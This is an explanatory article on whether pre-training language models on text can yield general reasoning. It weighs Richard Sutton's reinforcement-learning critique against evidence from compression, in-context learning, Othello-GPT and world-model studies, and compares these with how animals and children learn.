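# Can Pre-training on Text Produce General-Purpose Reasoning? Language Models Compared with Animals and Children

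## What is the dispute about?

A large language model is a computer program that reads and writes text. Developers build it mainly by training it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing. Widely used chatbots and coding assistants run on these models, which also solve hard problems in mathematics and programming. Some researchers think that predicting text is a workable foundation for general reasoning. Others think that animals and people become intelligent by acting and seeing what happens, and that a machine that skips this will never reason flexibly.

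The best-known critic is Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning (RL), in which machines learn from the rewards their actions bring. He explained his objections in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. Judging these objections requires some knowledge of how language models, animals and children get their abilities.

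### How developers make a language model

A language model works on tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. The usual way to choose the pieces, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours until the vocabulary reaches a set size. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per page but fewer examples of each token. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) has its readers weigh this trade-off when they build a model from scratch.

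The model itself is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Given some text, the network produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the one that comes next. The weights start out random. In pre-training, the first and broadest stage, developers run a very large body of text through the network and adjust the weights so that the token that actually came next receives a higher probability. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the quantity to maximise as

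$$J_{\text{PT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \right]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the body of text, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. Suppose the text reads "The capital of France is Paris". A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 scores about −1.6 at that position, and one that gives it 0.9 scores about −0.1. Each training step nudges the weights in the direction that raises the total. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies the right answer at every position.

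This is called next-token prediction. A model that has only been through pre-training is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may produce an answer, or it may produce more questions, because people also write lists of questions.

Language models are pre-trained on very large amounts of text. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) gives a figure of 7.1 trillion tokens for Instella-MoE, a model with 16 billion weights whose makers published the result of every major stage. The model was then trained on about 100 billion more tokens in "mid-training", using a mixture heavy in science, mathematics and worked reasoning. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), mid-training serves more to prepare the model for RL than to add knowledge, by getting it to check results, back out of dead ends and split problems into parts more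 often.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples of the behaviour that developers want, typically an instruction paired with a good response. The formula stays the same, except that only the tokens of the response count towards the score, so the model is still copying. Imitation learning means learning to act by copying the recorded actions of others, and behaviour cloning is the version in which the learner simply predicts what the recorded actor did next. Pre-training also fits that description if writing a token counts as an action, and whether it does is part of the dispute. Many developers then add preference tuning, in which the model trains on pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other.

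RL works differently. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, give its general aim as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T \,\big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner's policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each situation, $r_t$ is the reward for what it does at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The important difference from the pre-training formula is that RL averages over whatever the learner's own actions lead to, rather than over text that existed before training began. A change in the policy therefore also changes the experience the learner learns from next.

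The most important form for language models is RL with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks, such as mathematics and code, whose answers a program can check. The model writes an attempt, sometimes many thousands of tokens long. The program scores the result, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at the same problem and scores each against the group's average. Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) puts the number of attempts at hundreds to thousands per task. It also notes that the model must already have some chance of producing a correct solution, since there is nothing to reward if every attempt fails.

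In practice, developers combine these stages in elaborate ways. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the training of DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese model with downloadable weights. Its developers used fine-tuning and then RL to turn a base model into several specialists, for mathematics, coding, work as an agent and following instructions. They then trained a single model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text that the single model had written.

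Once people are using the model, its weights ordinarily stay fixed. Only the input changes, which includes the conversation so far, any documents in it, and the model's own working notes. In-context learning means adapting to a new task from that input alone. A user can give a model five invented words with their meanings and get sensible sentences that use them, but has to supply the words again in a new conversation. In *AGI is still a decade away* (2025), Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, told Patel that information in the weights resembles a hazy recollection of something read a year ago, while information in the input resembles working memory. Patel gave figures for the version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights. After pre-training, it has room in its weights for roughly 0.07 bits per token of training text, but it holds about 320 kilobytes of intermediate results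 for each token in its current input, some 35 million times as much.

### Where an animal's abilities come from

Animals are born with many abilities that come from evolution. Karpathy's example is the zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned how. A learner's prior is what it brings to a task before it has seen any data from that task, and a newborn zebra has a very good prior for running.

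The brain also keeps maturing after birth, and some of what looks like learning is probably growth. Dupoux and colleagues describe a common idea that an immature body may even help babies learn, because poor vision and muscles that move in linked groups leave them with a simpler world and fewer possible movements to sort out at first.

Animals also learn by predicting what they will sense. At six months, infants can tell individual monkey faces apart as well as human ones; by nine months they have specialised in human faces and largely lost the ability with monkeys. Their hearing narrows in the same way towards the sounds of the language around them. They also show surprise at magic tricks and seemingly impossible events, which psychologists interpret as a sign that a prediction failed. None of this learning requires a reward. Dupoux and colleagues call it learning from observation and put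 language modelling in the same category, a classification Sutton would dispute.

Animals and children also learn by trial and error. A child learning to walk rolls, crawls, stands, takes a few wobbling steps and falls, and she learns from the falls. This is RL in the sense of the second formula, and the rewards include pain and pleasure. In some species, individuals also learn from one another. A toddler with a new toy may bang it about, watch what another child does with it, or follow an adult's spoken instructions.

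A child switches among these ways of learning from one minute to the next and never stops learning. This is called continual learning, in which a learner keeps learning during use and retains what it learns, without a separate training phase and without losing old skills. A language model instead learns in stages, in an order that engineers have fixed.

### What the comparison measures

General-purpose reasoning here means reaching correct conclusions in several steps on new problems across many domains, including unpractised ones. When the kitchen light goes out, a person may try another bulb, notice that the fridge has also stopped, and conclude that a fuse has blown. The same person can work out a new route to the office when the railway closes, without formal training in either subject. A harder requirement is out-of-distribution generalisation, which means success on problems that differ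 in kind from those in the training data.

This definition is based only on results. Some of the disagreement arises because several people in the dispute define intelligence differently. Sutton prefers the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. By that standard, a system without goals is not intelligent, however many problems it solves. Patel's essay offers sample efficiency as one definition, meaning how much data a learner needs to become competent in a field. A system could then solve every problem put to it and still rate poorly because it needed so much data to learn how.

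Sample efficiency covers two quantities that are easily confused. Training efficiency is how little data a learner needs, starting from scratch, to become competent. A child who becomes a fluent speaker after a few years of ordinary talk has high training efficiency. Adaptation efficiency is how little new experience an already trained learner needs to master an unfamiliar task. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, by Patel's figure, and the previous sixteen years of seeing and moving count as earlier training. A learner can do badly on one measure and well on the other. If a model needed trillions of tokens to become competent but could then learn each new job in an afternoon, its poor training efficiency would matter mostly to whoever paid for the training.

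### Sutton's case, claim by claim

In the interview Sutton's objections come as a single outlook, but they make at least five claims, and different evidence bears on each.

- Text prediction models people and not the world. A world model is an internal model that predicts what will happen, including what follows from an action, and Sutton grants language models only the ability to predict what a person would say.
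- A language model has no goal. Predicting tokens does nothing to the outside world, so in his view there is no standard by which one output is right and another wrong.
- Animals do not learn by imitation. Sutton counts prediction and trial and error as the basic processes, and treats what people copy from each other as a small late addition.
- Imitation scales worse than experience. This extends "The Bitter Lesson", his 2019 essay, which argued that methods able to exploit growing computing power keep overtaking methods that build in human knowledge. Human writing is finite, and experience is not.
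- A system that stops learning is not intelligent in the relevant sense. The world is too large for anyone to teach all of it in advance, so an agent has to learn its own corner of it along the way.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. Even if no animal ever imitated anything, it would not follow that a machine cannot learn to reason by imitation, unless there is only one way to learn to reason. The claim about scaling is a forecast of which method will work best in the long run, and it could come true even if language models reason very well today. The complaint that learning stops is about what happens after release, so a developer could in principle address it without changing pre-training.

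In 2026, Sutton appeared in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* with Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder of their company Oak Lab. Javed said that developers can do as much pre-training as they want, and that the one big disagreement is over whether models should stop learning afterwards. Sutton still held that no animal learns from examples of correct behaviour, but he also called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough in the use of language, which he put at a fifth or a quarter of intelligence.

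### Who else holds what

Karpathy calls pre-training "crappy evolution", a practical stand-in for the process that equips animals at birth, and thinks it gives RL the starting point it needs. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (2025) that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He suspects that people have a better way of learning. Patel argued against Sutton that imitation gives a model a good prior, from which it can then learn by experience, though his later essay credits most of the recent progress to more and better data. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) that a model with frozen weights cannot copy the way a person keeps learning for years. He warns readers not to conclude from this that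 language models are stupid or can never reach superintelligence. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik argue that deployed models learn essentially nothing, because engineers do that work for them. They propose a machine that would switch by itself between learning from observation and learning from action.

### Pre-training alone, and systems that start from it

Developers now routinely follow pre-training with fine-tuning and a further stage, usually reinforcement learning (RL), before putting a model to serious use. In late 2025 Sutskever said, based on what people were saying on Twitter, that companies were already using more computing power for RL than for pre-training.

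The public argument often combines two questions. The first is whether pre-training can produce reasoning, which concerns what a base model can do before anyone has rewarded it for a correct answer. The second is whether a system built on pre-training can reason, which concerns the finished product, including its RL, its long written-out attempts and any tools it has. When a current model proves a new theorem, the proof is evidence about the finished product, but it is evidence about pre-training only if one can also show that the later stages did not supply the ability.

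Sutton's remarks about mimicry and missing goals fit a base model best. When Patel pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton accepted that such a system can have the goal of finding the proof. But he said mathematics differs from acting in the physical world, because working out the consequences of given assumptions is closer to planning, whereas the consequences of physical actions have to be learned.

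## How can predicting the next word teach a model to reason?

Pre-training scores a model only on how much probability it gave to the token that actually came next, not on its reasoning. The argument for pre-training is that some tokens are very hard to predict without working something out, so a model that keeps getting better at prediction will learn ways of working things out.

### What the score rewards

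Researchers usually flip the sign of the score, average it over tokens and call the result the loss, which training tries to make small:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 P_{\theta}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Suppose the answer in the line "37 × 24 = 888" is a single token. A model that can only guess might give "888" a probability of 0.001, for a loss of about 10 bits on that token. A model that can multiply and gives the answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.15 bits. A model that has learned only that this answer has three digits and ends in 8 (because 7 × 4 is 28) can spread its probability evenly over the 90 remaining candidates, for a loss of about 6.5 bits. Because learning part of the method lowers the loss, training can approach the full method through a series of small improvements.

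A model could also lower its loss by memorising answers. There are 8,100 ways to multiply one two-digit number by another, and a large network could store them all. For five-digit numbers there are about 8 billion, most of which appear in no text, so a method for multiplying is far more useful than a stored table. Anything that improves prediction lowers the loss, so experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model computes answers or recalls them.

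### Prediction as compression

The loss is measured in the same bits as the size of a computer file. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss et al., 2023) explains the link through arithmetic coding, a standard way to shrink a file without losing information. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next symbols in proportion to their predicted probabilities. It keeps the part for the actual next symbol and divides that part again. If the first letter is A and the model gave A a probability of 0.45, the interval shrinks to 0–0.45. At the end, anyone with the same model can recover the whole text from one binary number inside the remaining interval. Well-predicted symbols leave a wide interval, which takes few digits to specify. The number's length is within a couple of bits of the summed loss, so a model with a lower loss is a better compressor.

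This matters for reasoning because the shortest description of a body of data is often the rule that produced it. A million correct multiplications reduce to the questions plus a short program. The ideal case is the Solomonoff predictor, a theoretical device that averages over every possible program and gives a program of length $\ell(q)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$. For any program $q$, it satisfies

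$$-\log_2 S(x_{1:n}) \le -\log_2 q(x_{1:n}) + \ell(q)$$

This predictor's total loss exceeds that of the best program by at most the program's length, however much data arrives. But no computer can run this predictor, and ordinary training isn't guaranteed to find the shortest program.

Delétang and colleagues also tested an existing language model on images and audio. Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights and was trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their size and speech recordings to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the photographs to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, compressed the speech to 30.3%. Chinchilla's weights stayed fixed, so it was picking up the regularities of each patch from its input. These percentages exclude the size of the model. If the weights are counted, a gigabyte of Wikipedia compressed with even the much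 smaller Llama 2 takes up 14 times its original space. The experiment is good evidence that training on text produces a broadly useful predictor, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar and a predictor can exploit that without a long chain of inference.

### The detective novel

Sutskever gave a more intuitive version of the argument in *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022), an interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg. In his example, a detective is about to name the culprit on the last page of a mystery novel. An attentive reader can narrow the next word, a name, down to two or three suspects. A model that also guesses well has presumably understood something important about the plot. Sutskever added that understanding is a vague idea, whereas prediction is easy to measure and therefore easy to improve.

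He went further in a later interview with Patel, while still at OpenAI. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it, including the thoughts and feelings of the people who wrote the text. He thought a good enough model might surpass those people because, if asked what a person of exceptional insight would do, it could extrapolate from the ordinary people in its data.

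The weak point is the phrase "good enough", because a model can have an excellent average loss and still be bad at solving mysteries. If the novel is 100,000 tokens long and has eight equally plausible suspects, solving the mystery saves 3 bits on one token, which lowers the average loss over the book by 0.00003 bits per token. Slightly better guesses about commas would lower it more. Training strongly rewards reasoning only where the tokens that require it are common, or where one method helps with many of them. Arithmetic, computer code and worked solutions fit that description better than detective novels do.

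A standard network also does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, which limits how much it can work out before producing one. Sutskever told Patel that models were bad at multi-step reasoning internally but quite good at it when they could think out loud. Each intermediate result a model writes down becomes input for its next calculation, and textbooks, forum answers and commented code contain many examples of people writing down such results.

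### Where in-context learning comes from

Most documents have their own patterns. One may be in Portuguese, while another may be a price list that gives the currency only once. A model that works out these patterns from the first half of a document will predict the second half better, so next-token prediction rewards learning from the input, even though nobody designed it to.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, put this idea into mathematics. They imagine that each document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", which determines what tends to follow what. A good predictor then has to average over the possible concepts:

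$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept})$$

The last factor is the predictor's estimate of what kind of document it is continuing. Suppose the right concept starts out 100 times less likely than a rival, but each example in the prompt fits it four times better. After five examples, the odds are about 10 to 1 in its favour. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a prompt that lists Einstein as German and Gandhi as Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, gave "Polish" the highest probability. The prompt's format is strange, because real biographies don't jump from one person's nationality to the next person's name. Under the theorem, the right concept still becomes the most likely if each example carries more evidence about it than the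 format obscures.

The proof assumes that the model has matched its training data exactly and that the data included the concept behind the prompt. It therefore explains how a model selects a kind of task it already knows, but doesn't show that a model can do a new kind.

Whether a model gains this ability depends on its training data. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained models on handwritten characters from many alphabets. The models saw eight labelled characters and had to label a ninth. In the main test, the characters were new and the labels random, so the models could find the answer only in the eight examples. Models learned to use the examples when the training data were bursty, meaning that a character tended to turn up several times in one sequence, and when there were many rare characters.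 It also helped if the same character had different labels in different sequences. These conditions make memorising labels harder or less useful. Models that learned to use the examples were usually worse at recalling labels from training. They could do both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly as words are in many languages.

Natural language has all these properties, which helps explain why ordinary text works so well. Chan and colleagues also found that the type of network mattered. Transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models, learned in context, but older recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, did not. Recurrent networks did learn in context on Xie and colleagues' artificial data, so the advantage of transformers probably depends on the task.

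### The machinery, and how the explanation has changed

A transformer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and blocks called MLPs, which process each position separately. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that one mechanism, the induction head, accounts for most in-context learning. A head in an earlier layer first marks each token with the token before it. The induction head uses these marks to find what followed the current token the last time it occurred, and makes that more likely to come next. If "Zorblatt" followed "Professor" earlier in the text, the next "Professor" raises the probability of "Zorblatt", even if the model never saw the two words together in training.

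Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers during training. Induction heads formed at the same time as the models suddenly got better at using context. When the researchers changed the models' design so that the heads formed earlier or later, the improvement also came earlier or later. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. The evidence for large models was mostly correlational, and the researchers described their overall case as preliminary and indirect.

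Newer work has weakened the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models trained with no loss on tokens that an induction head could predict. They formed fewer and weaker induction heads but could still learn tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that induction heads are distinct from, but correlated with, function-vector heads, which carry a compact summary of the task. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the strongest induction head from small open models clearly harmed copying from context in three of them and had a weak effect or none in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP block in the same layer was at least as harmful.

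Researchers now also study when a model infers a new rule and when it recognises an old one. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, compared these strategies on three artificial tasks. In one, the model sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next colour. It can identify which of its training urns the balls came from, or it can count the colours so far, which also works for new urns. More variety in training favoured counting. With a moderate amount of variety, models first learned to count and later switched to recognising the training urns. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off in which a complex strategy must reduce the loss enough to offset its complexity. Their formula predicted the models' outputs almost perfectly without using the weights.

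Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced both strategies inside a two-layer transformer. Its data were Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before. To handle a new chain, the network used an induction head to count which symbols had followed the current one earlier in the sequence. If A has appeared eight times so far and B followed it six times, the estimated chance of B after the next A is 0.75. To handle a familiar chain, the network used a different circuit, which summarised the whole sequence and used the summary to retrieve stored probabilities. When the number of training chains was below one threshold, the network memorised them and failed on new ones. Above a second, higher threshold, it appeared to keep the counting method indefinitely. Between the two thresholds, it generalised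 for a while and then lost the ability.

These are tiny networks trained on artificial data, and the new chains came from the same family as the training chains, so they were new only in a limited sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, still lists several coexisting explanations of in-context learning. But the difference between recognising a known rule and inferring a new one matters for adaptation efficiency. Recognising a rule takes less input, so a model that masters a task from three examples may look like a fast learner when it was already trained on that task.

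### What a large model takes from its training documents

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) examines whether large models retrieve their reasoning or construct it, by estimating which training documents shaped their answers. The study covered two models from the company Cohere, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. It used influence functions, which estimate from a model's gradients how much a document raised or lowered the probability of a given answer, because deleting a document and training the model again to compare would take far too much computation. The study ranked 5 million documents by their influence on answers to 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions per model. The reasoning questions covered simple arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

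For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For reasoning questions, it appeared 7.4% of the time for the smaller model and never for the larger. Many of the answers missing from the top 500 were elsewhere in the sample but had little influence. A document that helped with one slope question tended to help with other slope questions that used different numbers. The most influential documents included code and mathematics that showed how to calculate a slope. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, ranked among the most influential about ten times as often as expected by chance. The models seem to have learned a procedure and applied it to new numbers. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) supports this interpretation with evidence that practice on abstract rule-governed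 sequences helps a model's later training on text.

The main weakness is that the 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, are only a sample of the training data, so the models may have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely for such basic arithmetic, partly because the influential documents were so obviously relevant and partly because the pattern mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning. The method also leaves out fine-tuning data and treats the attention heads as fixed. The models already answered the test questions well, so the results provide little evidence about harder reasoning or about transfer from one kind of problem to another.

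### Game boards inside a network

Researchers can also look for a world model inside the network. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Players place discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs trapped between two of the player's own. The training data contained lists of moves but no boards or rules. As *Agentic Large Language Models* recounts, Li and colleagues then trained probes, which are small separate programs, to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity, and the probes recovered the board. When the researchers edited this internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board and not on the real one.

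The editing matters most because a successful probe shows only that the information can be extracted, and a complicated probe might be computing the board itself. When changing the internal board changes the moves to match, that shows the model uses it. Later researchers found that a much simpler, linear probe is enough if it labels discs "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares linear probes with a baseline that guesses the board from the positions of the moves alone, without working out any flips. The probe for black and white reached 74.5% accuracy, no better than the baseline, while the probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 98.6%, which was 92% of the possible improvement over the baseline. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeats the test on seven families of language model and reports more direct support for the hypothesis.

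*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that Othello-GPT also computes in more than one step, first updating its internal board and then using the result to choose legal moves. Training for prediction alone produced this short chain of inference, in a game with fixed rules and very little hidden information. Evidence from general language models is less direct. Gurnee and Tegmark found that they could read the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from the internal activity of Llama-2. This shows that the model organises facts by place and time, but not how much it reasons with them.

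### Sutton's objection

Sutton would not accept most of this as evidence of a world model, since he thinks language models predict only what a person would say. He told Patel that the people they mimic have a model of the world, but that mimicking them does not build one.

Some of the disagreement is over what "world model" means. *MetaOthello* (2026) distinguishes two uses. Researchers who study the insides of networks mean an internal representation from which one could reconstruct the hidden state of things, such as the Othello board. In reinforcement learning, the term means something that explicitly predicts the next state from the current state and an action, which is how Sutton uses it. Othello-GPT comes close to having a world model in this second sense, since it computes which discs each move flips, but it does not use this to plan ahead or to win.

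The claim that models only copy people who understand the world is harder to defend for Othello. The best results came from computer-generated games, so there was no player whose understanding the model could have copied.

Ordinary text also contains many tokens that no writer chose. When a programmer types a command, the machine produces the next lines of the log. A chemist reports what was mixed and at what temperature, and then what colour the solution turned. The token after "37 × 24 =" depends on arithmetic. Predicting tokens like these requires knowledge of computers, chemicals and numbers, and knowing what people tend to say is of limited help. Many such records also give an action followed by its result, which is the form of knowledge Sutton asks for. Delétang and colleagues' results on images and audio support the same reply, because image data does not consist of things people say.

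But text is a selective record. People rarely write down what everyone knows, such as which way a dropped cup falls, and mathematicians leave the dead ends out of published proofs. A model in pre-training also cannot choose which experiment to run, so if two explanations fit everything anyone has written, it cannot test them as a child can. It can learn the answer only after someone publishes it.

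Sutton also complained that language models don't learn from surprise. Patel pointed out that a model can predict how a user is likely to respond when asked. Sutton replied that this is only an answer to a question, because the model will not change if the user does something else. The weights do change after a bad prediction during pre-training, but normally not after release, so his complaint applies to freezing the weights, not to what text can teach.

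### Good predictions from a bad map

The strongest evidence on Sutton's side comes from models that predict almost perfectly despite having a poor picture of what lies behind the data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate how this can happen with a modified game of Connect 4, in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random will make a legal move more than 99% of the time. Nearly perfect prediction therefore guarantees very little about whether a model has recovered the rules, although Vafa and colleagues prove that a model which always gets the set of legal next tokens exactly right must have recovered them completely.

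They tested this on Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections in their data. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points. The routes were the shortest ones, the shortest ones after some random variation in street lengths, or random wandering. They then checked whether a model could tell different situations apart, and whether it treated two routes as equivalent when they led to the same intersection and had the same destination. Finally, they forced detours by replacing some of the model's turns with other legal ones.

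| Training routes | Legal next turn | Tells different situations apart (recall) | Treats the same situation alike (precision) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, with variation | about 100% | 0.24 | 0.05 | 96% | 3% |
| Random wandering | about 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 99% | 100% |

The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, and a probe could identify its current location 91% of the time. Yet after a few wrong turns, it could no longer find a route to the destination. Vafa and colleagues also drew a map from the directions given by the model trained on random wandering, and even that map contained impossible streets and flyovers.

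Large language models showed a similar weakness on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that gave enough information. But when two sets of clues allowed exactly the same seating plans, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible, and its precision on that test was 0.21. A follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), reports that when good next-token predictors transfer to a new task, they often have little tendency to build on the true world model, and may rely on coarser summaries that are good enough for prediction.

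These tests are demanding. The taxi study counted a continuation as one the model allowed if the model gave every token a probability above 1%. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) criticises this approach for depending on such a sensitive threshold. The tests also require a world with known, exact rules. Most people would do badly on such a test of their mental map of their own city, although they would cope with a closed road better than the model did.

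The most useful finding is the difference between the training sets. All the taxi models learned by next-token prediction, but only those trained solely on efficient routes broke down. The model trained on random wandering had more data and was larger than the one trained on shortest routes, but a model trained on varied shortest routes was just as large as the random-wandering model and did no better than the small one. The same pattern appeared in Othello, where a model trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves, while one trained on computer-generated games played on almost perfectly. Experts seldom make bad moves, so their records contain few examples of what to do after one. Much human writing also has few examples of recovering from mistakes. Bug reports and forum threads record plenty of failures, but a model may make mistakes that no person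 would have made.

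## Do animals and children learn by imitation?

Sutton bases much of his case on biology. He told Patel that supervised learning (training on examples of correct behaviour) does not happen in nature, and pointed out that squirrels don't go to school. The two basic learning processes he recognises, prediction and trial and error, are well established, but his dismissal of imitation is less convincing for people than for squirrels.

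### Learning from reward

In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, Edward Thorndike showed that cats repeat actions that have brought a reward, and Ivan Pavlov showed that animals come to respond to a signal that regularly precedes food. Animals learn in these ways when something surprises them. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts how Leon Kamin's experiments with rats in the 1960s ruled out the simplest explanation, that animals connect any two things that happen close together. Once a rat had learned that one cue fully predicted an outcome, Kamin added a second cue alongside it, and the rat learned nothing about the new one, an effect psychologists call blocking. If the outcome also changes, for example because there is more of it, the rat does learn about the second cue.

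Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into a formula in 1972. In simplified form, the strength $V_i$ of each cue present changes by

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha \Big( r - \sum_j V_j \Big)$$

where $r$ is the reward, the sum is the reward that all the cues together predict, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. Suppose a light comes before juice worth 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.3. On the first trial the animal expects nothing, so the surprise is 1 and the light's strength rises to 0.3. On the second trial the surprise is 0.7 and the strength rises to 0.51. After many trials it is close to 1. If a tone now accompanies the light, the surprise is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, and the tone gains nothing, which is blocking. If the experimenter also doubles the juice, the surprise is 1 again and both cues gain 0.3.

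This formula treats a trial as a single event and has no place for time. In the 1980s Sutton and Andrew Barto extended it to a continuous stream of moments:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$$

Here $V(s)$ is the total future reward the animal expects from situation $s$, $\gamma$ discounts later rewards as before, and $\delta$ is the reward prediction error. Suppose an animal has learned that juice follows the light, and let $\gamma$ be 1 for simplicity. When the light comes on unexpectedly, the animal's expected future reward rises from 0 to 1, so $\delta$ is +1. When the juice arrives on schedule, $\delta$ is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to arrive, $\delta$ is −1.

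In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that midbrain neurons that release the chemical dopamine follow this pattern in macaques. Between 55% and 80% of the recorded neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted a reward, did not react to a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. Later experiments showed that dopamine can cause learning. When Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in rats, the rats learned about a cue they would normally have ignored because of blocking.

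Dopamine neurons' firing does not match reward prediction errors perfectly. *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus* reports that, of 44 neurons recorded in rats, 13 changed their firing significantly after unexpected rewards and only 7 did so when an expected reward was missing. Some dopamine neurons also respond when one reward replaces another of similar value, which a signal that measured only value would not do. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* argues that such findings complicate the theory without overturning it. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers to improve the theory significantly or abandon it.

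Under either view, this type of learning differs from pre-training in what the error contains. A reward prediction error is a single number that measures how much better or worse things went than expected, without identifying the action that would have been best. The error in next-token prediction has a value for every token in the vocabulary. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 and "Paris" is correct, training raises the score for "Paris" in proportion to the missing 0.8 and lowers the score for every other token in proportion to the probability the model gave it.

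Some of the errors animals learn from contain more information than a single number. Dudhabhate and Costa list errors that adjust movement among the types that drive learning, and these errors have a direction. For example, a hand that lands to the left of a cup needs to go further right next time. This is closer to supervised learning than Sutton's description allows, although the target comes from the animal's own aim and senses rather than from a teacher.

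### Learning from what happens next

Animals also learn without any reward. In experiments by Edward Tolman and others, they picked up associations while exploring freely and used them later, when a reward was available. An animal may also hear a tone before a light many times without getting a reward. If the light then comes to signal food, the animal may respond to the tone as well, though nobody paired the tone with food. Some studies have found that dopamine plays a part in this kind of learning too.

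Sutton accepts all this. He says animals get examples of "one thing that followed another" and can check a prediction against what follows. This looks a lot like pre-training, in which the next token supplies the right answer. But Sutton counts a token as an action, because it is something the model should say, and he says animals get right answers only for what they sense.

The distinction between sensation and action is less clear for a language model than for an animal. During pre-training, the model's predictions don't affect what text comes next, so the next token is more like a sensation. Once people use the model, its predictions become its output, and the same calculation serves as an action. A model that can predict the next line of a proof can therefore write it, whereas a squirrel that can predict where another squirrel will jump still has to work out how to move its own legs.

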